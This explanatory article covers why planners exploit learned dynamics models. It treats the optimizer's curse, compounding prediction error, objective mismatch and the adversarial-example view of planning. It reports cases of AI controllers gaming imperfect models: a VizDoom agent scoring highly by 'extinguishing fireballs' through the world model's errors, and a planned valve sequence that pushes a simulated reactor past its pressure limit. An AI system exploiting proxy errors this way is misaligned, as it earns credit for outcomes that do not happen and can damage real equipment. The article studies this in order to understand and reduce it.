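# Why planners exploit learned dynamics models, and whether modelling actions jointly with states prevents it

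## What does it mean to plan with a learned dynamics model?

Planning with a learned dynamics model is a way to control a robot, a vehicle or an industrial process. Engineers record how the system responds to actions and train a model, now usually a neural network, to predict those responses. A search procedure called the planner then tries many courses of action in the model and sends the one with the best predicted outcome to the real system. Trial and error in the model takes few resources and does not damage equipment. The same model can also be used for tasks that the engineers did not anticipate when they collected the data.

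The planner searches for the actions with the best predicted outcomes, and some actions score well only because the model's predictions for them are wrong. This weakness is usually called model exploitation. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) describes the result as a wide gap between what the model predicts for a plan and what happens when the system carries it out.

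### The planning objective

At each discrete time step $t$, the system is in a state $s_t$, a list of numbers that describes it. For a cart balancing a pole, these numbers are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The controller chooses an action $a_t$, here the force on the cart, and the system moves to the next state $s_{t+1}$. A reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ measures how desirable the step was, and the sum of the rewards is the return. Some tasks instead use a goal cost, the distance between the final state and the desired state, so lower is better. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead.

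The dynamics model is a function $f_\theta$ that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the squared error $\|f_\theta(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1}\|^2$ small on average over logged triples $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ of a state, the action taken there and the state that followed.

One such prediction covers a single step. To look further ahead, the planner unrolls the model: it feeds the predicted state back in together with the next action, and repeats this $H$ times. The planning problem is then

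$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\ \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(\hat s_t, a_t) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat s_1 = s_1,\quad \hat s_{t+1} = f_\theta(\hat s_t, a_t).$$

Only $s_1$ is observed. The model predicts each later state in the sum from the one before it, so an error at the second step carries over into the third and all that follow.

The actions in this formula are free variables. The maximum ranges over every sequence the system can accept, and the planner scores each one only by its predicted return, so it treats a sequence that never occurs in the data the same way as one that occurs a thousand times. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about models trained on expert demonstrations, where the data show expert behaviour but nothing keeps the planner close to it.

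### Planning towards a picture

The cart's sensors measure its four numbers directly, but a robot with a camera gets an image, and predicting the next image pixel by pixel takes a lot of computation. A latent world model avoids this by using an encoder to turn each image into a much shorter list of features, the latent state $z_t$. The dynamics model then predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The goal is given as an image of the desired outcome, which the encoder turns into features $z_g$. The planner minimises $\|\hat z_{H+1} - z_g\|^2$, the squared distance between the features predicted for the end of the plan and those of the goal. This requires no reward, and the planner can be given any goal that someone can photograph, provided the model covers it.

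Two systems of this type recur in the recent literature. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, a network pretrained on images, as a frozen encoder, so only the predictor learns from the robot's data. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduces LeWM, a smaller system that trains the encoder and predictor together, with an extra loss term that keeps the encoder from mapping every image to the same point. LeWM represents an image with one feature vector instead of DINO-WM's 196 and plans up to 48 times faster.

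A low cost in such a system means that the predicted features are close to the goal's features. Whether the object on the table ends up in the right place depends on whether the predictor is correct and whether the features differ between the right place and a wrong one.

### How a planner searches

In PushT, a benchmark on which researchers have tested both systems, a round pusher has to push a T-shaped block into a target pose. Each action is a two-dimensional displacement. LeWM groups five actions into one action block and predicts one latent state per action block. With a horizon of five action blocks, the planner has to choose 25 actions, or 50 numbers.

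The simplest planner is random shooting. It draws a large batch of action sequences at random, unrolls the model along each one, and returns the sequence with the best predicted outcome. It draws only one batch, so the result can be no better than the best sequence in it.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) repeats the draw and learns from each round where to draw next. Maes and colleagues run it on PushT as follows:

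1. Draw 300 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, which starts with mean zero and unit variance.
2. Unroll the model along each sequence and compute the predicted cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, known as the elites.
4. Replace the mean and variance of the Gaussian with those of the elites, and draw again.

After 30 rounds, the planner returns the mean of the final distribution. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a variant that keeps 10 elites, and count 9,000 cost evaluations per plan. Their plans are six blocks long, so each decision about where to push takes 54,000 calls to the model. Each round narrows the distribution around the sequences the model rated well in the round before. The final mean may not be one of the sequences the planner scored, and Maes and colleagues note that it isn't guaranteed to be the best plan available, even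 by the model's own measure. They also warn that CEM becomes hard to apply in large action spaces.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples action sequences around a current plan and unrolls the model along each, but it averages all of them, giving more weight to those with lower cost. *Aggressive Deep Driving* (2017) uses MPPI to steer a car, sampling thousands of trajectories at every time step.

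Gradient-based planning does without sampling. A neural network is differentiable, so one can compute how the predicted cost $C$ would change with a small change in each action. The planner starts from an arbitrary sequence, unrolls the model once, and moves every action a little in the direction that lowers the cost:

$$a_t \leftarrow a_t - \eta\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial a_t},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Then it unrolls the model again. A setting for DINO-WM in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) takes 100 such steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, over a horizon of five. Each step costs one unrolled prediction and its derivatives, where a round of CEM costs 300 predictions, so the method is attractive when there are many actions to choose. In practice it has often done worse. Zhou and colleagues solved 86% of their PushT problems with CEM and 28% with gradient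 descent on the same DINO-WM model, executing each plan from start to finish.

### Replanning

Executing a whole plan without observing the system along the way is called open-loop control. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller executes only the first part of the plan, observes the system's new state, and plans again from there. Implementations differ in how much of the plan they execute before replanning. *DWM* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that executes the first action and then runs a new search, while LeWM's standard protocol executes all five blocks before observing again. Many implementations start the new search from what remains of the old plan.

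Controllers replan because predictions get worse the further ahead they go. A plan may be right about the next few steps and wrong about the fifth block, but the error does no harm if the controller discards that block. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of DINO-WM, replanning raised CEM's success rate from 74% open loop to 96% on Wall, a task in which an agent has to pass through a door to reach a point in another room. On PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a target in a maze, it raised the rate from 80% to 98%.

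Replanning also makes bad plans harder to notice. If the first plan leads the agent to the wrong side of the wall, the second starts from there with a fresh image and may well succeed, and the benchmark records one success. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, reported success with and without replanning for DINO-WM on Wall. The first plan solved 54% of the problems, and the second raised the total to 88%. The higher figure is a fair measure of the whole controller, at least for tasks where the agent can recover from a wrong start, but it is misleading as a measure of the search, since almost half of the first plans failed. Neither figure shows why a plan failed. The planner may never have found a good action sequence, or it may have found one and preferred another that the model wrongly rated higher. Tian and colleagues are among those who have separately measured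 how often the second happens.

### Where the data end

All these planners use the model as a function that they may evaluate at any state and any action. Training checked it only at some of them. The behaviour distribution $\mu(s,a)$ is the distribution of states and actions in the logged data, and the training loss is an average over it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\,\big\|f_\theta(s,a) - s'\big\|^2,$$

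with $s'$ the state that actually followed. The support of $\mu$ is the region where it puts any probability at all. Outside the support the loss puts no constraint on the model, and in thinly covered parts it puts very little. A request for a prediction at a state and action that $\mu$ makes very unlikely is an out-of-distribution query. The network returns a prediction there too, in the same format as everywhere else and with no warning attached.

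A dynamics model of a car might be trained on a year of ordinary commuting, in which the driver steers by a degree or two on the motorway and turns the wheel to full lock at walking pace in car parks. A planner might then use the model to predict what happens at full lock and 110 km/h. The speed and the steering angle are each common in the data, but they never occur together. More steering means a tighter turn in the data, so the model may well extrapolate that pattern and predict a very tight, clean turn, whereas the real car would slide. Checking the speed and the steering angle separately would not flag the combination as unusual.

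People who build driving controllers choose training data that covers more of the behaviour the model will have to predict during planning. *Smooth Model Predictive Path Integral Control without Smoothing* (2021) uses 70 minutes of human driving that deliberately includes sliding manoeuvres at small, medium and large steering angles. *Learning Terrain-Aware Kinodynamic Model for Autonomous Off-Road Rally Driving* (2023) uses data from a simulator, which made risky manoeuvres such as sudden acceleration possible. Random noise was added to the drivers' commands because the planner, MPPI, would later query the model with very noisy command sequences.

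The latent world models are trained on quite varied behaviour distributions. DINO-WM's data for Wall are 1,920 trajectories of random actions. For TwoRoom, a similar task with two rooms and a door, Maes and colleagues used a simple noisy rule that walks straight to the door and then straight to the target, so the data cover little of what happens when an agent wanders off or pushes against the wall. The PushT data come from expert demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues raised DINO-WM's success on PushT from 8% to 92% by increasing the data from 200 trajectories to 18,500 of the same kind. These datasets are fixed before planning begins, whereas Boney and colleagues add each episode that the planner produces to the data and retrain. The behaviour distribution therefore shifts with the planner's behaviour, and a mistake in one episode becomes training data for the next.

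Being out of distribution is a matter of degree. Jia and colleagues write that a world model predicts well near its training data and worse away from it. How far a planner can move from that data before the predictions become too inaccurate to use depends on the task and the model, and the planner can't determine that distance from its objective.

### Generative models of sequences

The models so far take an action as input and return a state. Generative sequence models instead learn the distribution of whole sequences and can produce new ones. An autoregressive sequence model predicts each element from all the elements before it. To generate a sequence, it samples an element, appends it and repeats, as language models do with words. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from corrupted training examples. It generates by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small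 steps, which lets it work on all parts of a sequence at once. According to the theory of denoising summarised by Boney and colleagues, this produces realistic examples because, for Gaussian noise, the best denoiser moves its input in the direction in which the log-density of the noisy data rises most steeply.

DINO-WM's predictor is autoregressive only in that it predicts each frame's features from those of earlier frames. It takes actions as inputs and does not estimate how likely they are. A generative model can treat actions as part of the sequence, as the Trajectory Transformer did in 2021, and learn their probabilities from the data.

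## Why can searching harder produce worse plans?

With a perfect dynamics model, a larger search never produces a worse plan, because the best of 1,000 action sequences is at least as good as the best of the first ten. With a learned model, the planner ranks sequences by predictions that contain errors, and a larger search finds sequences with larger errors as well as better plans. Depending on where the errors lie, the extra search may raise the real return, leave it unchanged or lower it.

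### Choosing the highest prediction selects for error

Let $v_i$ be the return that plan $i$ would earn on the real system, and $\varepsilon_i$ the model's error about it. The planner has access only to their sum, the predicted value

$$\hat v_i = v_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Suppose the error in each plan's estimated value is zero on average. A plan can rank first because its true value is high, because its error is high, or both. The winning plan therefore tends to have a positive error, even though a plan picked at random does not. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

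Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $i^*$ be the plan with the highest prediction and $i'$ the plan that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

The first step holds because $v_{i'}$ is the highest true value, and the second because $\hat v_{i^*}$ is the highest prediction. The right side is the error of one fixed plan, which averages zero. The chosen plan's error, on the left, is never smaller, so it averages zero or more.

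In the examples that Ben-Haim reproduces from the 2006 paper, all options have the same true value and the estimates have independent normal errors. The highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average with three options, and by 1.54 with ten. The excess shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the paper first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) changed the expected excess from 0.22 to 0.54.

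The excess is also smaller when the errors are correlated across plans. If a model overrates every plan by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so only differences in error between plans can affect the choice.

### A case where more search still helps

Suppose that true values and errors are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, and that the planner compares 1,000 candidates. The predictions then have variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prediction is about 4.6. To see how much of that is real, one can use the formula for the expected true value of a plan given its prediction:

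$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid\hat v]=\mu+\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(\hat v-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean true value and $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ are the standard deviations of true values and errors. Here the fraction is one half, so the chosen plan is worth about 2.3.

The chosen plan's predicted value is twice its true value, but the search was still worthwhile. With only ten candidates, the chosen plan would have had a predicted value of about 2.2 and a true value of 1.1. Half of each gain in predicted value is real, however many candidates the planner adds. The errors do make the planner miss better plans, since the best of the 1,000 has a true value of about 3.2, but they never make a larger search worse than a smaller one.

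The gain from searching harder can shrink to almost nothing when the candidates hardly differ in true value, and CEM's later, narrower rounds tend to produce such candidates. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) ran 128 candidates from CEM's final population in the simulator for each test state. They then compared the candidate the model ranked first with the one that had the best true outcome. As they added candidates, the model's choices stopped improving, while choices based on true outcomes kept getting better. Their explanation is that, among $L$ nearly tied candidates with independent normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's expected error grows like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log L}$, while there is little true value to gain.

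### A case where more search makes plans worse

Now suppose the planner chooses between two kinds of plan. Familiar plans resemble the training data. Their true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model's prediction errors have standard deviation 0.1. Unfamiliar plans combine states and actions that rarely occur together in the data, such as turning the steering wheel fully at motorway speed. Most of them are bad. Their true values have mean −3 and standard deviation 1, and the model's prediction errors have standard deviation 3. The errors still average zero for both kinds. For each kind, the table gives the expected predicted and true values of the plan with the highest predicted value.

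| Candidates of each kind | Best familiar plan, predicted | Best familiar plan, true | Best unfamiliar plan, predicted | Best unfamiliar plan, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −2.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.9 | −2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 7.2 | −2.0 |

With five familiar and five unfamiliar plans, a familiar plan has the highest prediction about six times in ten, and the plan the planner returns is worth about −0.2 on average. With 1,000 of each, an unfamiliar plan has the highest prediction almost every time. That plan is worth about −2.0, even though the candidates include a familiar plan worth 3.2.

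Predictions for unfamiliar plans have a low mean, −3, but a standard deviation of about 3.2, so about 24 of the 1,000 are predicted to score higher than the best familiar plan. For these plans the fraction in the formula above is only one tenth. A prediction of 7.2 is 10.2 above the mean, so the expected true value is −3 + 10.2/10, or −2.0.

More search raises the true value of the chosen plan, whether the planner is choosing among familiar plans or unfamiliar ones. The harm comes when it switches from familiar to unfamiliar plans, which happens once it has enough candidates to find one whose value the model greatly overestimates. After the switch, more search helps again, but so slowly that an unfamiliar plan would need a predicted value of 27 before its expected true value reached zero. An overall check of the model would give little warning, because predicted and true values have a correlation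 of 0.65 across all the candidates.

The planner switches to unfamiliar plans only if the model's errors are larger where the data are thin. If the errors had standard deviation 1 for both kinds of plan, the highest prediction would be about 4.6 among 1,000 familiar plans and about 1.6 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner would keep choosing familiar plans, and a larger search would keep improving its choice.

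Rare large errors can also make a harder search produce worse plans, even if the plans they affect are no worse than the rest. Suppose that the plans' true values follow a standard normal distribution and the model predicts them exactly, except that it overrates one plan in 1,000 by 20. The true value of the planner's choice averages about 1.5 with ten candidates and 2.3 with 100. With 1,000 it falls to 1.4, because the candidates now usually include an overrated plan, which the planner chooses whatever its true value.

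Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, state the turning point exactly for MPPI, which weights each candidate by the exponential of its predicted return. Let $\eta$ be the strength of the search, so that candidate $i$ has a weight proportional to $e^{\eta\hat v_i}$, and let $p_\eta$ be the resulting distribution over candidates. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\eta}[v]=\operatorname{Cov}_{p_\eta}(v,\hat v).$$

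A stronger search raises the expected true return of a plan drawn from the weights as long as predicted and true returns have a positive covariance under those weights. In the two-kinds example, the covariance starts positive but turns negative as weight moves to the unfamiliar plans with the highest predictions. Bakshi and Bose mostly test a learned reward with the true dynamics, but the argument applies to any source of error in the predicted return. In their experiments, harder search lowered the true return on most tasks but raised it on one in which a robot arm opens a window.

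Selecting among models works the same way as selecting among plans. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method that passes the same state and action through several models and uses the most favourable prediction. This tends to pick the model with the highest variance, so the method relies most on its least accurate model.

A planner that knew how large its errors were could correct for them. It would apply the formula to each prediction and rank plans by expected true value, putting the familiar plan's 3.2 above the unfamiliar plan's −2.0. Smith and Winkler proved that this Bayesian correction removes the curse. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. Getting them is the hard part for a planner, because it must estimate the model's error in regions where it has little data.

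### Why longer plans have larger errors

The examples treated the error in a plan's value as a single number. In a real planner it builds up over the steps of the prediction. Let $e$ be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the real dynamics, which limits how fast differences can grow: two states a distance $d$ apart are at most $Ld$ apart after the same action. If the predicted state is a distance $d_k$ from the true one after $k$ steps, the next step can stretch that distance by a factor of $L$ and add a new error of up to $e$. Since both start from the same observed state,

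$$d_{k+1}\le e+L\,d_k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d_H\le e\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})=e\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1},$$

where the last form requires $L\ne1$. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) states this result for deterministic dynamics. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version for random transitions in which $L$ is the smaller of the model's Lipschitz constant and the real system's.

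With $L=1.2$ and $e=0.01$, the bound is 0.07 after five steps, 0.26 after ten and about 1.9 after 20, which is 187 times the one-step error. With $L=1$ it would be 0.2 after 20 steps, and with $L=0.9$ it would never exceed 0.1. A pole balanced upright has $L$ above 1, since a small difference in its angle grows as it falls. Small differences shrink for a ball rolling to rest at the bottom of a bowl.

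Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is tight for linear deterministic models. In most other cases the error stays well below it, partly because errors at different steps point in different directions and cancel. This cancellation is less reliable when a planner chooses the actions, because the planner is likely to select a sequence whose errors all push the prediction towards high reward.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares predicted with received returns for several planners and finds only a modest effect of horizon. The predictions were too high by about 2.1 at a horizon of ten steps and about 2.5 at 30. Part of this excess comes from the function that estimates the return beyond the horizon, which is deliberately fitted to the high end of the data. The comparison between horizons is also inexact, because the ten-step figures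 pool a larger set of models. The purely gradient-based planner overestimated returns the least at ten steps and the most at 20 and 30, though the planners never differed by more than about 0.25. A planner that combines gradients with MPPI sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) analyses the effect of the horizon by comparing how the model and the real system rank policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. It calls a model exploitable if one policy ranks above another in the model but below it in the real system. For systems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that any set of policies containing all small variations of some policy includes such a pair, unless the model ranks every pair correctly or gives every policy the same value.

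The two policies may differ by a negligible amount, so the paper also bounds the size of such a reversal. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the model's distribution of next states and the real one. If the effective horizon is shorter than $\sqrt{\epsilon/\delta}$, no policy can be better than another by more than $\epsilon$ in the model and worse by more than $\epsilon$ in the real system. The bound on the reversal therefore grows with the square of the effective horizon. With $\delta=0.001$, it is 0.1 out of a maximum return of 10 at an effective horizon of ten steps, and 10 out of a maximum of 100 at a hundred steps.

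### Why more action dimensions give the search more room

A longer plan also has more numbers for the planner to choose, ten for each action block in LeWM's version of PushT. Even if the planner could choose only the sign of each number, one block would allow 1,024 plans and five about $10^{15}$. DINO-WM's largest PushT dataset has 18,500 trajectories, so training can have covered only a tiny share of the possible combinations.

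If each pattern of signs had its own independent normal error, the largest error would be about 3.2 standard deviations for one block and about 8 for five. Similar plans share much of their error, so the real difference is smaller, but the largest error still grows with the number of dimensions.

A planner needs a good search method to exploit the largest of $10^{15}$ errors, because three hundred random sequences would almost certainly miss it. Each round of CEM or step of gradient descent instead builds on the last one's improvement in predicted value. If part of that improvement is error, the next round or step can increase the error.

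### Why a low validation loss does not bound the error of the chosen plan

The compounding bound requires a limit on the one-step error wherever the plan goes, and Asadi and colleagues require that limit to hold at every state and action. Training and validation measure the average error over the behaviour distribution, which can be low even when the error in some region is large. Suppose a model's error is 0.01 almost everywhere, which gives a mean squared error of 0.0001, but is 1 in a region that contains one in a million logged transitions. The region adds only 0.000001 to the loss, or 1%. If a planner sends the system into that region, the model's error is a hundred times its usual size at every step there.

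More validation data of the same kind would not solve this, since it too would almost never come from that region. Measuring the error on the planner's own candidates is more informative, but the average can still hide a large error on the top candidate. Bakshi and Bose show that if the errors on $N$ candidates have standard deviation $\sigma$, the error on the top candidate can be as much as $\sigma\sqrt{N-1}$ above the average. It reaches this bound when the model overrates that one candidate and makes the same error on all the others. They sample 256 plans, so $\sqrt{N-1}$ is about 16.

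They also measured how misleading the usual check, accuracy on held-out data, can be. They trained a reward model on 500 synthetic preference labels for a task in which a robot arm opens a drawer. The model ranked held-out pairs of recorded behaviour correctly 88% of the time, but on the planner's proposals, its predicted returns had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns.

A model can be very wrong about a terrible plan without changing which plan the planner chooses, as long as it doesn't make the terrible plan look excellent. *Goal-Aware Prediction* (2020) proves that a planner can still choose the best action sequence if the model's error on each sequence stays below a limit. The limit rises linearly with how much worse the sequence is than the best one. Squared prediction error gives two errors of the same size equal weight, even if one leaves the ranking of plans unchanged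 and the other puts a bad plan on top.

### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training maximises the likelihood of the observed next states (the probability density the model assigns to them), while the planner maximises reward. The usual procedure assumes that improving the likelihood also improves the reward.

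To test that assumption, they collected 1,000 models of the cart and pole and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and used CEM to plan with them. They compared each model's reward with its likelihood on several datasets. Models with higher likelihood on data from successful runs tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend on data that covered the whole range of states and actions. For the cart and pole, they also tested the controller after each pass through the training data. When they trained probabilistic models on the full range of states, the reward peaked at a very different point in training from where the validation loss was lowest.

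A further experiment adapted adversarial attacks on classifiers to the dynamics model itself. The search started with a cart-and-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and looked for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. One such change cut the reward to 98 and slightly raised the likelihood. The plans were much the same as before except around one time step, where the altered prediction changed the outcome.

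This result shows that two models with nearly the same likelihood can lead to very different control performance. Lambert and colleagues deliberately searched for the worse model, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. The comparison across thousands of models is better evidence on that point. Lambert and colleagues also tried giving training data near an expert's trajectory more weight. This improved performance when data were scarce, but it requires a good trajectory before planning begins.

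The mismatch persists in current world models. Lu and colleagues continued training LeWM and DINO-WM models in 18 configurations, and prediction error fell in all of them. For DINO-WM on PushT, a 25% drop in prediction error closed 57% of the gap between the model's choices and choices based on true outcomes. For LeWM on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, a 23% drop closed only 8% of the gap, which was within statistical noise.

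*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers part of an explanation. The researchers split each model's error into a part shared by all candidate plans from the same starting state and a part that differs between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the differing part improved the ranking of plans more than correcting only the shared part. None of the 16 showed a clear advantage for correcting the shared part. But when they executed the selected actions in a separate test with LeWM, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks, so the size of each part doesn't show which one matters more.

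Min and colleagues also tested an extreme case by removing the loss term that keeps LeWM's encoder from mapping every image to the same point. Prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but the planner's success rate also fell on every task. If all outcomes have nearly the same features, the model can predict those features almost perfectly, but the planner can no longer distinguish good plans from bad ones.

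## In what sense is an exploited plan an adversarial example?

Lambert and colleagues attacked a dynamics model by changing its parameters. Attacks on image classifiers usually change the input instead. A planner does much the same, since it searches over actions while the dynamics model stays fixed. Several groups have therefore described planning with a learned model as an adversarial attack. The comparison explains much of what goes wrong, but some of the conclusions it suggests from image classification don't apply to plans.

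### Adversarial examples for classifiers

An image classifier $f_\theta$ gives an image $x$ a score for every class, and a loss $\mathcal L(f_\theta(x), y)$ measures how badly the scores fit the correct class $y$. Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the parameters $\theta$. The same calculation can give the gradient with respect to the pixels, which an attacker can use to change the image in ways that increase the loss until the classifier gets it wrong. The altered image is an adversarial example.

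The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, needs a single step. The attacker adds to the image

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal L(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

Every pixel value moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, a person sees no difference. Projected gradient descent is a stronger version that takes several steps, bringing the total change back within $\epsilon$ after each one.

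Such a small change can have a large effect because the pixels all push in the same direction. To first order, the loss rises by

$$\epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose they lie between 0 and 1, and the slope of the loss with respect to each value has a size of 0.001. Changing every value by $\epsilon = 0.01$ in the direction that increases the loss then raises it by about 1.5, which cuts the probability of the correct class to less than a quarter of its original value. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the loss by about 0.004, so ordinary test images are unlikely to expose the weakness.

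The limit $\epsilon$ does not apply to fooling images. The attacker starts from noise or a simple pattern and keeps changing it until the classifier assigns a high score to some class. Tian and colleagues made a mosaic of coloured blocks that a standard classifier labels a tabby cat with probability 0.99. *When DNNs go wrong*, a 2017 research summary, describes an attempt to fix the problem by adding fooling images to the training data as negative examples. Even after 15 rounds of retraining, the researchers could always make new images that fooled the network. According to the summary, this happens because the region of input space that a classifier assigns to a class can be much larger than the part that real images of the class occupy.

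### From images to plans

The parts of an attack on a classifier correspond closely to the parts of a planning problem:

| Attack on a classifier | Planning with a learned model |
|---|---|
| Image | Action sequence |
| Target class | Goal |
| Score for that class | Predicted return, or predicted cost with its sign reversed |
| Attacker | Planner |
| Gradient with respect to the pixels | Gradient with respect to the actions |
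| What the image really shows | What happens when the system executes the plan |

Gradient-based planning even uses nearly the same algorithm as a gradient-based attack on a classifier. The attacker changes pixels to raise a class score, while the planner changes actions to lower a predicted cost. CEM corresponds to an attack in which the attacker can see the classifier's scores but not its gradients.

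Henaff, Whitney and LeCun (2017), in *Model-Based Planning in Discrete Action Spaces*, noticed that exploited plans resemble adversarial examples when they planned by gradient descent in tasks with a fixed set of actions. Some plans consisted almost entirely of valid actions and had a low predicted error, yet led to the wrong final state. Boney and colleagues made the comparison most directly in 2019, when they called planning an adversarial attack on the agent's own model and said that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to exploit the model this way. Janner and colleagues developed their joint sequence models, the Trajectory Transformer of 2021 and a diffusion planner of 2022, partly in response to this problem. In the 2022 paper, they wrote that plans optimised against a learned model often look more like adversarial examples than like good trajectories.

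### The agent that put out fireballs

The best-known case comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which built a video-game agent from three parts. An encoder compressed each frame of the game into a short vector. A recurrent network predicted the next vector from the current vector, the action and a memory it carried from step to step. A controller, consisting of a single linear layer, chose each action from the current vector and the recurrent network's memory.

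The encoder and the recurrent network together formed the world model. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller with CMA-ES, a sampling method similar to CEM. Each candidate was a set of controller parameters, so CMA-ES searched for a policy rather than a single action sequence.

The task was a scenario in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved if the average over 100 games is above 750. The controller trained entirely inside the world model.

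The controller achieved a high score in the simulated game, partly by putting out fireballs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that no player can do that in the real game. The world model wrongly predicted that certain movements would make a fireball vanish, and the search kept controllers that made those movements because they survived longer. The search algorithm, CMA-ES, uses no gradients, so steep gradients can't be the whole explanation for model exploitation. The controller also had information that no player has. Its inputs included the recurrent network's memory, so it could respond to the internal state of the simulated game as well as to the picture.

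Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the model noisier. The recurrent network outputs a probability distribution over the next vector, and a temperature $\tau$ controls how widely the samples vary. At a higher temperature, the same movement leads to different outcomes in different simulated games. A trick that depends on one exact prediction then fails in many of them, and its average score drops. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the work, describes choosing $\tau$ as a trade-off between realism and exploitability.

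At a temperature of 0.1, the model was almost deterministic and the monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Controllers trained in this model got the maximum score there most of the time, but did worse than random play in the real game. This failure differs from the vanishing fireballs because the search had no trick to discover. Every behaviour scored well in the model, so the scores could not be used to predict which one would survive in the real game. The final controller also learned inside the model, but it solved the real game.

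A short calculation shows which errors noise can remove. Suppose a planner adds independent noise $\xi$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to every action before it computes the predicted cost $C$. The average cost is then approximately

$$\mathbb E\big[C(a+\xi)\big]\approx C(a)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial a_i^2}.$$

The second derivatives are large at the bottom of a narrow dip, so the average is well above the cost at the bottom. In a broad valley the two are almost equal. Noise therefore makes the search avoid low costs that depend on exact actions. It helps little when the model is wrong over a wide range of actions, for example when it predicts that a car grips the road at any speed and steering angle.

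Henaff and colleagues derived a similar penalty and tested noise on a task in which an agent carries objects between places. Without noise, the plans got 27.5% of the moved objects right. The best noise level raised this to 49.4%, and doubling that level reduced it to 40.1%. A penalty that only pushed the plans towards valid actions gave no improvement at any strength.

### What the comparison explains

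Steep gradients with respect to the input are a problem for planners as well as classifiers, though they arise differently. A plan for PushT has 50 numbers where an image has 150,528, so there are far fewer small effects to add up. But the planner applies the model repeatedly, and the effect of the first action on the final prediction is a product of derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial \hat z_{H+1}}{\partial a_1}=\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \hat z_H}\cdots\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \hat z_2}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial a_1}.$$

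The product can grow with every step, as prediction errors do. The real dynamics may amplify small differences too, so steepness alone isn't a fault. But training fits the predicted next states without directly constraining how the predictions change with the actions. Agrawal and colleagues note that there is no particular reason for the resulting gradients to be well behaved.

Exploited plans also resemble fooling images in combining a very good score with a badly wrong prediction. Boney and colleagues give an example from a simulated industrial chemical reactor with three valves, where the task was to raise the product rate from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. They trained a recurrent model on data from a conventional controller and planned by gradient descent. The resulting plan switched the valves abruptly. When they ran it, the reactor behaved very differently from the model's prediction and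 exceeded its pressure limit of 300 kPa.

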